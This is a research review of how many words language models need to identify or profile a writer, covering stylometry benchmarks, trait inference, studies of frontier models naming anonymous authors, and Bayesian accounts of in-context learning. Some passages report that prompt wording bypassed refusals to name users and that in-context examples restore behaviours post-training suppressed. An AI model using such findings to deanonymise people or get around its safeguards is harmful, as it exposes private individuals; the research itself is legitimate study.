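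Accuracy also depends on how much known writing each candidate has. With one 140-word fragment from each of the 145 students, the classifier was right about 2% of the time. With nine fragments from each, it was right about 10% of the time. In a second dataset, of essays by 13 American students, increasing the known writing from about 300 to 3,000 words per person raised accuracy from 27% to 51%. A traditional rule of thumb is 10,000 words per author.

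An attribution test therefore involves two lengths, that of the known writing and that of the disputed text, and a published minimum often refers to only one. When Eder found that 2,000 words were enough, the methods could compare them with whole novels by the same author. For a base model, the known writing corresponds to the author's work in the training data, and the disputed text corresponds to the context. So 2,000 words of context might be plenty for Trollope but far too few for someone who left three forum comments online.

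### Short texts and large pools

In a much larger recent test, *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) collected 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages. The collection includes social media posts, news, fiction and research papers, and ranges from single sentences to long extracts. They tested three simple methods and 47 neural models, without training the neural models to recognise authors. For an ordinary language model, they averaged the internal activations over all the tokens in each document and treated two documents as similar if their averages pointed in nearly the same direction.

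One task is retrieval, in which the model ranks 21,808 candidate documents by their similarity to a given document. Success@5 is the share of attempts in which at least one of the top five is by the given document's author. Guessing would succeed less than 0.05% of the time.

The other task is verification, deciding whether two documents have the same author. The model accepts a pair when the similarity between the documents exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it accept more pairs by different authors but reject fewer by the same author. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally frequent, so lower is better.

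| Length in tokens | Success@5, Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | Success@5, best model | Success@5, character n-grams | Lowest equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.135 | 0.187 | 0.157 | 0.104 |
| 11–100 | 0.202 | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.078 |
| 101–500 | 0.439 | 0.439 | 0.300 | 0.060 |
| Over 500 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.437 | 0.048 |

Retrieval improves most between the second and third rows, at around a hundred tokens, or about 75 English words. Even with more than 500 tokens, the best model fails to put the right author in its top five almost half the time. The simple comparison of character n-grams does better than Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model, at ten tokens or fewer, but worse above that length.

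Studies need to report scores separately by text length because an average can hide the effect of length. In *GerAV* (2026), a test of German authorship verification, about two-thirds of the 15,505 samples in the mixed test set have fewer than 52 words, and only 83 have more than about 930. An overall score on that set therefore mostly reflects performance on short messages.

### How strong is a match?

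At an error rate of 4.8%, comparing a document with all 21,808 candidates produces about 1,000 false matches. Retrieval can therefore fail often even when verification looks nearly solved, because the correct candidate has to score higher than all the others, while verification involves only one pair at a time.

Forensic linguists deal with the same problem by reporting a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed similarity if one person wrote both texts divided by its probability if two people did. A court can then use Bayes' rule to combine this ratio with the other evidence about the suspect. If a method gives only yes-or-no answers and has an equal error rate of e, a yes has a likelihood ratio of (1 − e)/e. By this formula, the AuthBench results give likelihood ratios of about 9 to 1 for the shortest documents and 20 to 1 for the longest, or 3.1 and 4.3 bits. If any of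 1,000 people could equally well have written a threatening letter, a match at 20 to 1 raises the probability for one suspect from 0.1% to about 2%.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how similar two texts are, so a full forensic calculation can give more evidence for a very close match and less for a marginal one. Even so, 3.1 bits from ten tokens is surprisingly high, and the design of the test probably explains much of it. The test counts every candidate document by someone else as a different-author pair, whatever its language. English is the most common language in the collection but accounts for only 23% of the documents, so most candidates for an English message are in another language and can be rejected without comparing style. If all the false matches were also in English, the false-match rate among English candidates would be more than four times as high. A forensic examiner would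 want that rate, because the other suspects presumably write in English too.

### Topic mistaken for style

Subject matter can identify an author even more easily than language. In AuthBench, the best Success@5 was 0.838 for research papers and 0.088 for media reviews. Huang and colleagues attribute such differences to stable conventions and personal regularity in some genres. Another likely reason is that researchers often write several papers about the same problem, while reviewers write about a different film each time. A model that matched papers on the same enzyme would score well without detecting style.

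Huang and colleagues warn that length, genre and language are correlated in their collection. Their software also cuts very long documents into pieces, so some matching pairs may come from the same book and share its characters and setting. Some of the rise from 0.135 to 0.543 may therefore be due to the kind of text rather than the number of words.

Luyckx and Daelemans found a similar effect in a smaller experiment. Eight Dutch-language students had each written about nine set topics, and the researchers tested each topic separately. With character trigrams, accuracy ranged from 28% to 90% across topics, although the eight students were the same each time. The test fragment always came from the same essay as the training fragments. One topic was a recently read book, and any student who chose an unusual one would have repeated its title and characters' names across all ten fragments.

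A fairer test of style uses a new subject. In a 2004 competition whose results Luyckx and Daelemans reproduce, systems learned from essays by 13 students on three topics, then had to attribute essays on a fourth. Each essay had about 850 words. The best system identified 11 of the 13 authors, and the worst identified 2. Good methods can recognise a student's style in a new essay of under a thousand words, but 13 essays are too few to estimate their accuracy precisely.

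Topic is legitimate evidence of authorship for a base model. If the context mentions Alan Breck Stewart and the year 1751, inferring that Stevenson is the author will improve the model's next-word predictions, even if the inference uses nothing about his style. But the same model might not recognise Stevenson in a letter on an unrelated subject. Measuring how many words a model needs to identify an author by style therefore requires varying the topic or removing it.

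### Why a stylometric minimum is not a limit for language models

Most of these experiments use closed-set attribution, in which the test supplies a list of candidates that includes the true author. Open-set attribution means naming the author without a list. AuthBench is in between, because it has thousands of candidates but always includes at least one document by the true author.

A closed list of candidates supplies much of the information needed to identify an author. With 25 equally likely candidates, the odds against the true author start at 24 to 1, or 4.6 bits. At the illustrative rate of 0.05 bits a word, reaching even odds takes 92 words, compared with 400 for a million candidates. A base model has no such list unless the context provides one, so it may need more text than a stylometric method that chooses among 25 novelists.

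On the other hand, a frequency profile throws away evidence that a language model can use. It gives the same numbers for "only he said so" and "he only said so", although where a writer puts "only" is a matter of habit. If s is any summary of a text, such as its frequency profile, then for any two authors A and B

$$D\big(p(s\mid A)\,\|\,p(s\mid B)\big)\;\le\; D\big(p(\text{text}\mid A)\,\|\,p(\text{text}\mid B)\big)$$

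On average, a profile that summarizes a text contains no more evidence than the full text. A perfect reasoner with the full text would therefore do at least as well, on average, as the best possible method that sees only the profile.

Gorman (2022), in *Universal Dependencies and Author Attribution of Short Texts with Syntax Alone*, shows how much evidence of authorship can lie outside vocabulary. Gorman used software to label each word with its grammatical properties and those of the word it depends on, then deleted the words. In "the trained European who fought at his side", for example, "side" depends on "fought", and "his" depends on "side". James Fenimore Cooper, who wrote that phrase, used this construction unusually often, while Mark Twain avoided it in *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*.

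A classifier had to choose among 20 novels by 20 authors using only such labels. With random samples of English, it was right 98% of the time at 500 tokens, 74% at 100 and 54% at 50, compared with 5% for guessing. For Polish, whose word endings carry more grammatical information, it reached 88% at 100 tokens. These lengths are far below Eder's minimum, but the task was easier in one respect, because the classifier trained on other samples from the same novels. It could therefore rely on features of a book, such as present-tense narration, that the author might not use elsewhere.

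Llama's AuthBench scores also come from a summary of the text, as did Jeong and Rockova's results with GPT embeddings. The summary is an average of Llama's activations over a whole document, which obscures the order of what happened in the text, and Llama was not trained to make that average reflect authorship. Its Success@5 of 0.543 therefore shows that some information about the author remains after averaging, but not how much the model had beforehand. Newer attribution methods, including *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025), use a language model's probabilities for the text instead.

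A model with access to more evidence may still fail to use it, especially if its training data included very little by that author. A base model may therefore need fewer than Eder's 2,000 words, or fail even with more. It might recognise Henry James from one long sentence, or fail to recognise Stevenson from all of *Catriona*.

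## How many words does a language model need to recognise a writer?

A language model can often tell what kind of person wrote a text from one or two hundred words of it. Sometimes it can also name the writer from that much, but only if it was trained on a lot of that person's other writing. Even a long text may not be enough to identify most people. The large tests of whether models can name writers have all used post-trained models, which can miss or withhold a name even when their predictions reflect who is writing.

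### Native language, education, location and age

The clearest measurements of text length concern a writer's native language. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, tested two post-trained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on English texts by learners with nine different native languages. The researchers masked personal names, places, nationalities and non-English words. They then put an opening sentence before each text, such as "An English learner whose first language is Turkish wrote the following text", and measured how well the model predicted what followed:

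$$S(\ell) = \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid c_\ell,\, x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})$$

Here c_ℓ is the opening sentence with language ℓ filled in, and x_t is the t-th token of the learner's text. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text for a speaker of that language. All nine languages were equally common in the test, so by Bayes' rule the language with the highest score is also the most probable.

The larger model picked the right language for 96% of essays from the TOEFL English exam, which averaged 348 words, and for 92% of essays from a second collection, which averaged 193. Guessing would give 11%. When the researchers kept only the first 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 words, the large gains often came between 50 and 150 words, and further text sometimes added less. The kind of text also matters. The same model was right for 84% of transcripts of spoken English, even though they averaged 472 words and it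 had only six languages to choose from.

The same rough conversion we used for the novels gives about 34 bits per thousand words for these 193-word essays, because a perfect reasoner needs about 6.5 bits to become 92% sure of one native language among nine. N-gram tracing got 2 to 7 bits per thousand words from novels. Part of the gap must come from the task, because a Turkish speaker's English differs more from a Japanese speaker's than one novelist's prose does from another's.

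Uluslu and colleagues also asked the models directly for the writer's native language, which worked less well than comparing probabilities for both models, at every length and on every dataset. With full texts, the smaller model was right only about half as often when asked directly, so its probabilities contained information about the writer that was missing from its answers. However, the probability method supplies each language in the opening sentence. It shows that the model can predict how Turkish speakers write English, but not that it works out the writer's language when nothing in the context suggests one.

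*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, tested whether GPT-3.5 could infer other traits from dating profile essays, using about 300 words from each person. The model was right about gender for 86% of people, ethnicity for 82% and college education for 79%. A baseline that used only population proportions scored 50%, 60% and 56%. Excluding profiles that explicitly stated gender lowered accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%, so the model did not need those statements.

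GPT-3.5 was right only 66% of the time about whether someone was over 30, and its probabilities were no better than the baseline's. On sexual orientation it was right 67% of the time, against 93% for the baseline. A reader who lets weak hints in the text outweigh a strong prior about how common each answer is will make this kind of mistake.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models much more text per person, about 11 comments from each of 520 Reddit users, and asked nine models to infer eight traits. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It was right about sex 98% of the time, location 86%, age 78%, education 68% and income 63%. One example comment mentions waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers use in Melbourne, and those two words reveal the writer's location almost by themselves.

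Those percentages would be lower for Reddit users in general, because Staab and colleagues chose forums where people tend to reveal such things and scored only the traits that human readers had inferred with reasonable certainty. But direct statements can't account for all of the result, because GPT-4 still got 55% of the locations right after software had removed every place name it detected.

A writer's age remains hard for models to infer from a short text. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, each about 35 to 60 words long, by students aged 17, 28 and 45. When the models had to match the answers to the students, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, while three other models did no better than guessing. When Lee withheld the ages and asked for estimates, Claude Fable 5 gave an acceptable age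 for the 17-year-old (within three years, or a range that included 17) only 26% of the time, and the three weakest models never did.

Much of the model's success at matching therefore came from the list of ages. Lee chose these answers because they go against stereotype (the youngest student wrote the most formally), so they show that a model can take formal writing as a sign of an older writer, but not how often models misjudge age in general. A base model could make the same mistake and continue a careful teenager's essay as if an adult had written it.

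### Gwern and Kelsey Piper

Much of the interest in naming authors comes from two informal demonstrations. In one, Janus, who wrote "Simulators", gave the GPT-4 base model a comment by Gwern Branwen, followed by the words "comment by". The model assigned Gwern's name a probability of about 92%. The comment was about 300 words long, according to *Language Models Model Us*.

Gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. The comment's subject also made the website easy to guess, and the model gave much probability only to other LessWrong commenters. When Janus tried the same prompt with a comment by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, the model gave her name a probability of only about 6%. After Gwern's comment, it had given her name about one in 18,000, so her own comment raised the probability about 1,100 times, which is about 10 bits of evidence. A weaker base model, davinci-002,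 got only about 2 bits from the same comment, so the number of words needed depends on the model as well as the writer.

The other demonstration used a post-trained model. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column about a foreign political comedy. It named Piper as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other well-known columnists. Opus 4.7 also named Piper from a school progress report and a college application essay written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from fiction. A friend got the same result for the column on another computer, which makes it less likely that the model relied on Piper's account details.

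Piper then tried writing by friends who publish little under their own names. The model failed to name them, but several times it named other members of the same circle. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) reports a similar pattern in conventional attribution. When the true author was not among the candidates, a classifier tended to choose someone who shared the author's traits, such as their generation. Even a perfect reasoner would make this kind of mistake if its list of candidates were incomplete.

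These anecdotes probably exaggerate what the models can do, because people are more likely to report a correct guess than a miss. The results were also unstable. Opus 4.7 correctly named one little-known blogger about 90% of the time on one day and about 15% on the next, apparently with the same prompt. The blogger later found that the newer Opus 4.8 refused more often and never guessed correctly, though another user reported one success and one failure with it. A drop like this could mean that the newer model had less knowledge of the writer, or that post-training had changed how it responds to such requests.

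### One text and no list of candidates

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether models could name the writers of 18,677 human-written texts. Each model received one text and had to name its author, give evidence and state its level of confidence. It had no web access or other tools, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. This is a pure form of open-set attribution, because all the model's knowledge of possible authors has to come from training.

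A model might have memorised a published text along with its byline, so the researchers used only texts that were private or very recent. The largest set has 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public. A co-author who had helped run the conference did that part of the study alone, so that nobody else on the team saw the reviews. The public texts all appeared online after 22 September 2026, and the best model in the study, Claude Fable 5.2, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026.

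| Texts | Number | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Other private reviews, by six people | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| Public peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |
| Papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |

The papers are a slightly easier test than the rest because any co-author's name counted as correct. A detector labelled about half of the public reviews as AI-written, and those are harder to attribute because they contain little of the reviewer's own style. With those reviews excluded, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers.

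A list of candidates helped considerably. The researchers repeated the test on 2,000 of the ICML reviews with the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers in the prompt, and Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the model named about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have. Many of the reviews it had failed to attribute without the list must have contained enough evidence to pick the reviewer out of thousands, but the model had not come up with the name.

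Fable 5.2's stated confidence also helped predict whether it was right. On the public texts, its average confidence was 17.5% and its accuracy 27%, so it was somewhat underconfident. When it stated a confidence of at least 25%, which it did for a quarter of the texts, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers were wrong names given with a confidence of 80% or more. Language models' stated confidence isn't this reliable in general. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%, and Lee found that for five of the six models in the age test, higher confidence did not go with better answers.

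### The effect of length

Desai and colleagues found that longer stories were easier to attribute. The stories ranged from 181 to 20,947 words, and Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 13.8% of those under 500 words and 43.3% of those over 4,000 words.

Those percentages come from 4 of 29 short stories and 13 of 30 long ones. With so few stories, the true rates could plausibly be from 5% to 31% for the short stories and from 27% to 61% for the long ones. The two groups also have different authors. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of the 71 stories by writers with no profile there. If the long group had even a few more stories by famous writers, its score would be higher regardless of length. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to cut the same stories at several lengths, as Uluslu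 and colleagues did with learners' essays.

The private reviews come a little closer to such a comparison. They include 132 meta-reviews, which summarise a paper's other reviews and are much shorter than ordinary reviews. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 68% of the ordinary reviews and 31% of the meta-reviews. Two people wrote all the meta-reviews, probably the two most senior contributors, since conferences usually give that job to senior researchers. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior contributors, but only 21% of the meta-reviews. If these are the same two people, a change of author can't explain the drop. Length may not fully explain it either, because a meta-review repeats other people's opinions and contains fewer of its author's own.

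Length made almost no difference when the "author" was an AI company. Desai and colleagues asked the models which company's system had produced a text, and measured the effect of length on 973 English texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google systems. Fable 5.2 identified 971 correctly, including all 29 under 500 words. Opus 5.5 was correct about 98% of the time at every length. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy rose from 95% on texts of 500 to 999 words to 99% on longer ones, but the longer texts also differed in genre. A few hundred words are more than enough because a company's style is a broad category with few plausible alternatives and a great deal of text online.

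### Familiarity with the writer

The Reddit comments show the effect of familiarity more cleanly than the stories show the effect of length. Each comment has at least 200 words of the user's own text, and the researchers removed comments that contained the username or linked to personal pages. They grouped the rest by how often the user had posted in the same forum during an earlier 12-month period.

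| User's posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

How often someone posts only roughly indicates how much of their writing a model has read, because developers don't publish their training data and may use some forums more than others. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. So Desai and colleagues also gave each model a name or username by itself and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its success at naming Reddit users better than the users' activity did.

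In the study, recognition rates differed far more between familiar and unfamiliar writers than between short and long texts. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right every time for 92.7% of the 96 comments by the most familiar users, but for only 0.4% of the 281 comments by users it rated completely unfamiliar. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 40 of the 71 stories by writers it rated as fairly familiar or better, and 1 of the other 135.

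The rating also worked for Reddit usernames, few of which can belong to famous people. This suggests that a model bases its rating at least partly on exposure to a person's work, not just on their fame. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2's success at recognising a reviewer correlated only weakly with how many papers the reviewer had published (0.13) and how often others had cited the reviewer (0.11). It correlated more strongly (0.31) with how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of web text.

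The arithmetic of evidence explains why familiarity matters so much. The calculations for a perfect reasoner assumed that it knew exactly how each candidate writes. A language model has only an estimate, which it formed from whatever it read in training. Let A be the true writer, Â the model's estimate of how A writes, and B its estimate of a typical writer of the same kind. The average evidence per word in favour of A's name, against the typical writer, is then

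$$D(A\,\|\,B) - D(A\,\|\,\hat{A})$$

The first term measures how distinctive the writer is, and the second measures how wrong the model is about this writer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A differs from the typical writer by 0.05 bits a word, and that A's name needs 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds. If the model was trained on a lot of A's writing and its error is only 0.01 bits a word, each word provides 0.04 bits, so the name needs 500 words. If the model was trained on only a few pages and its error is 0.045 bits a word, the name needs 4,000 words. If the model was trained on nothing by A, its best estimate of A is the typical writer, so the two terms are equal and the words provide no evidence for the name. An unfamiliar name also starts from a lower prior, as Barnes's did, so it needs more bits to reach even odds.

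The number of words a model needs to name a writer depends on the writer. A few hundred can be enough for a columnist or a prolific forum user, but the model might not name someone who has published nothing even after reading a whole book by them, unless the book revealed their identity in some other way.

Fable 5.2 named the exact model behind 64% of AI-written texts from three systems released before mid-2025, whose names and output had had time to spread across the web. For systems released in 2026, it named the exact model for 1 text out of 1,792. It usually identified the company if it was Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but tended to name one of that company's older systems. Similarly, a model can place an unknown person in the right profession or circle of friends but name someone better represented in its training data.

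### Subject matter and wording

A model might name a paper's authors just by knowing who works on the subject. To test this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that a detector had labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on that problem. It named at least one author for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, the share rose to 53%. When Opus 5.5 was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author for 76% of the papers.

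Knowledge of the field explains a large part of the model's success with papers, but much less of its success with reviews. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer correctly 2% of the time when given the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% when it had the full review.

However, the full text of a review contains its author's opinions, references and areas of knowledge as well as their style. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, but for only 17% of the others. In one review that it attributed correctly, the author had written "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", which narrows down the possible authors. The explanations that models give for their answers may not show which clues mattered. Claude correctly named Piper, but The Argument describes some of the reasons Claude gave as nonsense.

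Rewriting a text is a better way to separate its wording from its content. Desai and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon to disguise each author's style while keeping the content the same. The share of private reviews for which Opus 5.5 named the author then fell from 41% to 16%. For Reddit comments it fell from 17% to 10%, and for papers only from 35% to 31%. The exact wording therefore provides a lot of the evidence in a review, whereas most of the evidence in a paper survives rewording. The rewriting may also have blurred some of the content, so these drops are not an exact measure of style.

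A base model that has identified a researcher mainly from a paper's subject may continue with the right opinions and references without reproducing the researcher's sentences.

### From naming to continuing a text

The models in these tests wrote out observations and reasoning before naming a writer, whereas a base model continuing someone's essay has to predict the next word immediately. Desai and colleagues measured how much reasoning contributes by running the models at several effort levels on the same 442 Reddit comments. For users whom Fable 5.2 rated as very familiar, accuracy was 88% at low effort and 89% at maximum effort. Accuracy rose from 8% to 38% for users it rated as a little familiar, although this group contained only 19 accounts, and from 0% to 8% for unfamiliar users.

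The text was the same at every effort level, so extra reasoning gave the model no more evidence. It probably helped the model recall names that it knew only faintly. A base model would presumably behave more like a model at low effort, naming familiar writers readily and missing most of the others. This comparison is only approximate, because even at low effort these models list their evidence before answering.

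Post-training can also stop a model from giving a name that it is able to give. The researchers tested Fable 5.2 on 500 Reddit comments with several setups, always without tools. When they sent a short question through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model named the right user for 22 comments. When they sent the same question directly through Anthropic's programming interface, it named 157 correctly. With a longer prompt that asked for a best answer even when the model was unsure, it named 181 correctly. Most of the missing answers in Claude Code were refusals, and the model often explained that a wrong guess could harm someone. These differences are as large as those between strong and weak models, and they don't depend on the number of words in the text.

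Some evidence suggests that post-training changes a model's answers more than the underlying information. In AuthBench, Huang and colleagues compared the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, without asking either version for a name. At every text length, the rates at which the two versions put a document by the same author in their top five differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Post-training seems to have left this information almost unchanged, although the model is small by current standards and finding similar documents is not the same as recalling a name.

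A base model can also imitate a writer it cannot name, since it may pick up an unfamiliar writer's habits from the context. In the naming tests, this would count as a complete failure.

Researchers could measure recognition in base models directly by cutting a text at many lengths, adding a byline after each cut and recording how the probability of the true author's name grows. Janus's test measured that probability at a single length, for two people.

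## Do language models update as Bayes' rule says?

Nothing in a language model's design makes it apply Bayes' rule. A model that predicted text perfectly would weigh the possible writers perfectly, but real models don't, and any evidence they fail to use increases the number of words they need to identify the writer.

Most research on this question concerns in-context learning, in which examples in the context change a model's predictions without changing its weights. The examples usually illustrate a task rather than a writer's style. In these experiments, small models trained on artificial data often come close to following Bayes' rule, while large language models follow it only roughly.

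### Inferring a hidden concept

Language models can learn from lists of worked examples, which is puzzling because ordinary web pages contain few such lists. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that models acquire this skill from ordinary documents, because predicting a document well requires inferring something that stays the same throughout it.

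They imagine a program that produces each document in two steps. It draws a concept θ from a prior, then generates the text with a hidden Markov model, which moves through a series of hidden states and emits a token at each one. The language model receives only the tokens. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. In a biography, for example, a state that produces a name usually leads to one that produces a nationality, then one that produces an occupation.

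Suppose a prompt has "Albert Einstein was German" on one line, "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" on the next, and then "Marie Curie was". A model that infers the biography concept will predict "Polish". But biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so these jumps could count as evidence for a wrong concept.

Leaving aside the priors, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one θ* after n examples is

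$$\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)} = e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}$$

where rₙ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If rₙ settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens if the right concept is distinguishable, meaning that for every wrong concept

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

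The left side sums the KL divergence over the k tokens of one example, which gives the average evidence for the right concept. The right side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence from the start of an example and the separator before it. If each token provides half a bit of evidence and the misleading evidence can reach three bits, the examples must be longer than six tokens to meet the condition. When the condition holds, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. When a wrong concept is too similar to the right one to meet the condition, the error still falls as the examples get longer.

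The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly. To see what actual networks do, Xie and colleagues built a dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens from five equally common concepts. They trained small transformers and LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) on it, then tested them on prompts of up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long.

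Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 64 examples of ten tokens each gave 60% accuracy for a 4-layer transformer, 85% for a 16-layer one and 96% for an LSTM. A perfect reasoner could have answered every test correctly, so the transformers fell well short. A 12-layer transformer predicted ordinary documents as well as the 16-layer one but reached only 81% on the tests, and the theory doesn't explain that difference.

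The control experiments support the main idea. The networks failed to learn from examples when all the training documents shared one concept, when the training data had random transitions between tokens, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

### From concepts to authors

An author resembles a concept in the ways that matter most to the proof. Both usually stay the same throughout a document, and evidence for each accumulates at a rate given by the KL divergence.

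The proof also suggests that one long passage should identify its author more clearly than the same number of words in short excerpts, because each break between excerpts may mislead the model. This advantage is less certain in real prose, where a continuous passage repeats words and so provides less new evidence.

GINC is much more favourable than the web in other ways. It has five concepts with equal priors and about two million tokens of training text for each, whereas the web has millions of authors with very unequal priors, most of whom have published far less text. A novelist can also change voice between characters, whereas a GINC document keeps one set of transition probabilities throughout.

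The most important difference concerns unfamiliar writers. The proof assumes that the right concept appeared in training, and the GINC networks failed when it hadn't. If large models had the same limitation, they could imitate only authors who appeared in their training data.

### A formula for the learning curve

If a model follows Bayes' rule, its predictions should improve with the number of examples in a particular way. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this curve. Suppose there are M possible tasks, that task m has the prior ρₘ, and that it gives each example the probability Pₘ. If all the examples are alike, n of them have the likelihood Pₘⁿ, so the posterior of each task is proportional to ρₘPₘⁿ. Averaging the tasks' predictions with these weights gives the probability of the next example:

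$$p(\text{next example}) = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}$$

Real examples have several tokens and vary in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues multiply n by an efficiency coefficient, K. They also group the wrong tasks together. With a plus sign for the right task and a minus sign for the rest, the formula becomes

$$p(\text{next example}) = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

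Each example adds K log₂(P⁺/P⁻) bits to the log-odds of the right task. Suppose that the right task has a prior of one in a thousand and gives each example a probability of 80%, that the other tasks give 40%, and that K is 1. Each example then provides one bit of evidence. The model's probability for the next example is 40% at the start, 60% after ten examples and 80% after twenty. This curve is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again, because the posterior of the right task rises from 11% to 89% between the seventh example and the thirteenth.

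Arora and colleagues compared this formula with three others on GINC. The usual choice is a power law, in which the loss falls steeply over the first few examples and then more and more slowly. The other two, a bounded power law and a logistic curve, level off at both ends. The researchers trained their own transformers and fitted each formula to the learning curves. To measure the fit, they divided the typical error by the average observed probability.

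| Formula | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when predicting the rest from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Bayesian law, alternative grouping | 0.028 | 0.060 |
| Bayesian law, no grouping | 0.027 | 0.182 |

All the formulas fit a complete curve about equally well. The Bayesian law extrapolates best, but only with one way of grouping the wrong tasks. With another, it extrapolates about as well as the power law. With no grouping, it has 31 parameters for the five concepts and extrapolates worst.

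On GINC, the fitted parameters are better evidence for the Bayesian account because the researchers knew the true priors. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, like the true priors, and K tended to rise with the length of the examples.

Nobody knows the true priors of large models, so there is no such check for them. Arora and colleagues fitted the formulas to seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian updating, but don't claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian.

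### The prior before and after post-training

Researchers can use the formula to distinguish two ways post-training might suppress a behaviour. It could lower the behaviour's prior, so that the model needs more evidence before adopting it, or it could damage the model's ability to learn the behaviour from context.

Arora and colleagues fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B Base and to Instruct, its post-trained version. The tests included harmful requests and three sets of personality questions with unwanted answers. Post-training had lowered Instruct's priors for the unwanted behaviours, but with enough examples in context, the posteriors in both versions rose until they levelled off near their maximum.

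In log-odds terms, lowering the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million adds about ten bits to the evidence required. If each example provides one bit, that is about ten more examples.

This result comes from a single pair of models, and it relies on parameters from a formula that fits no better than the alternatives. Post-training can also change more than the prior. When the researchers trained small GINC models on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, the models gave lower probabilities to typical tokens within each concept, including the favoured concept.

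### A test with imagined evidence

A model's learning curve can have a Bayesian shape even if the model doesn't update in a Bayesian way. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a more direct test. Suppose a model sees 50 tosses of a biased coin. It can predict the next toss immediately, or it can first invent 25 more tosses and then predict the one after those. The invented tosses contain no new information about the coin. Some invented sequences will have extra heads and raise the prediction, but others will lower it, so the average prediction should stay the same:

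$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_1\ldots Z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_1\ldots Z_n)$$

Here Z₁ to Zₙ are the observed tosses, and k can be any number of steps ahead. This is called the martingale property, because a martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. Any Bayesian reasoner that treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant has this property. The test can therefore rule out that a model is Bayesian in this sense, but it can't confirm it.

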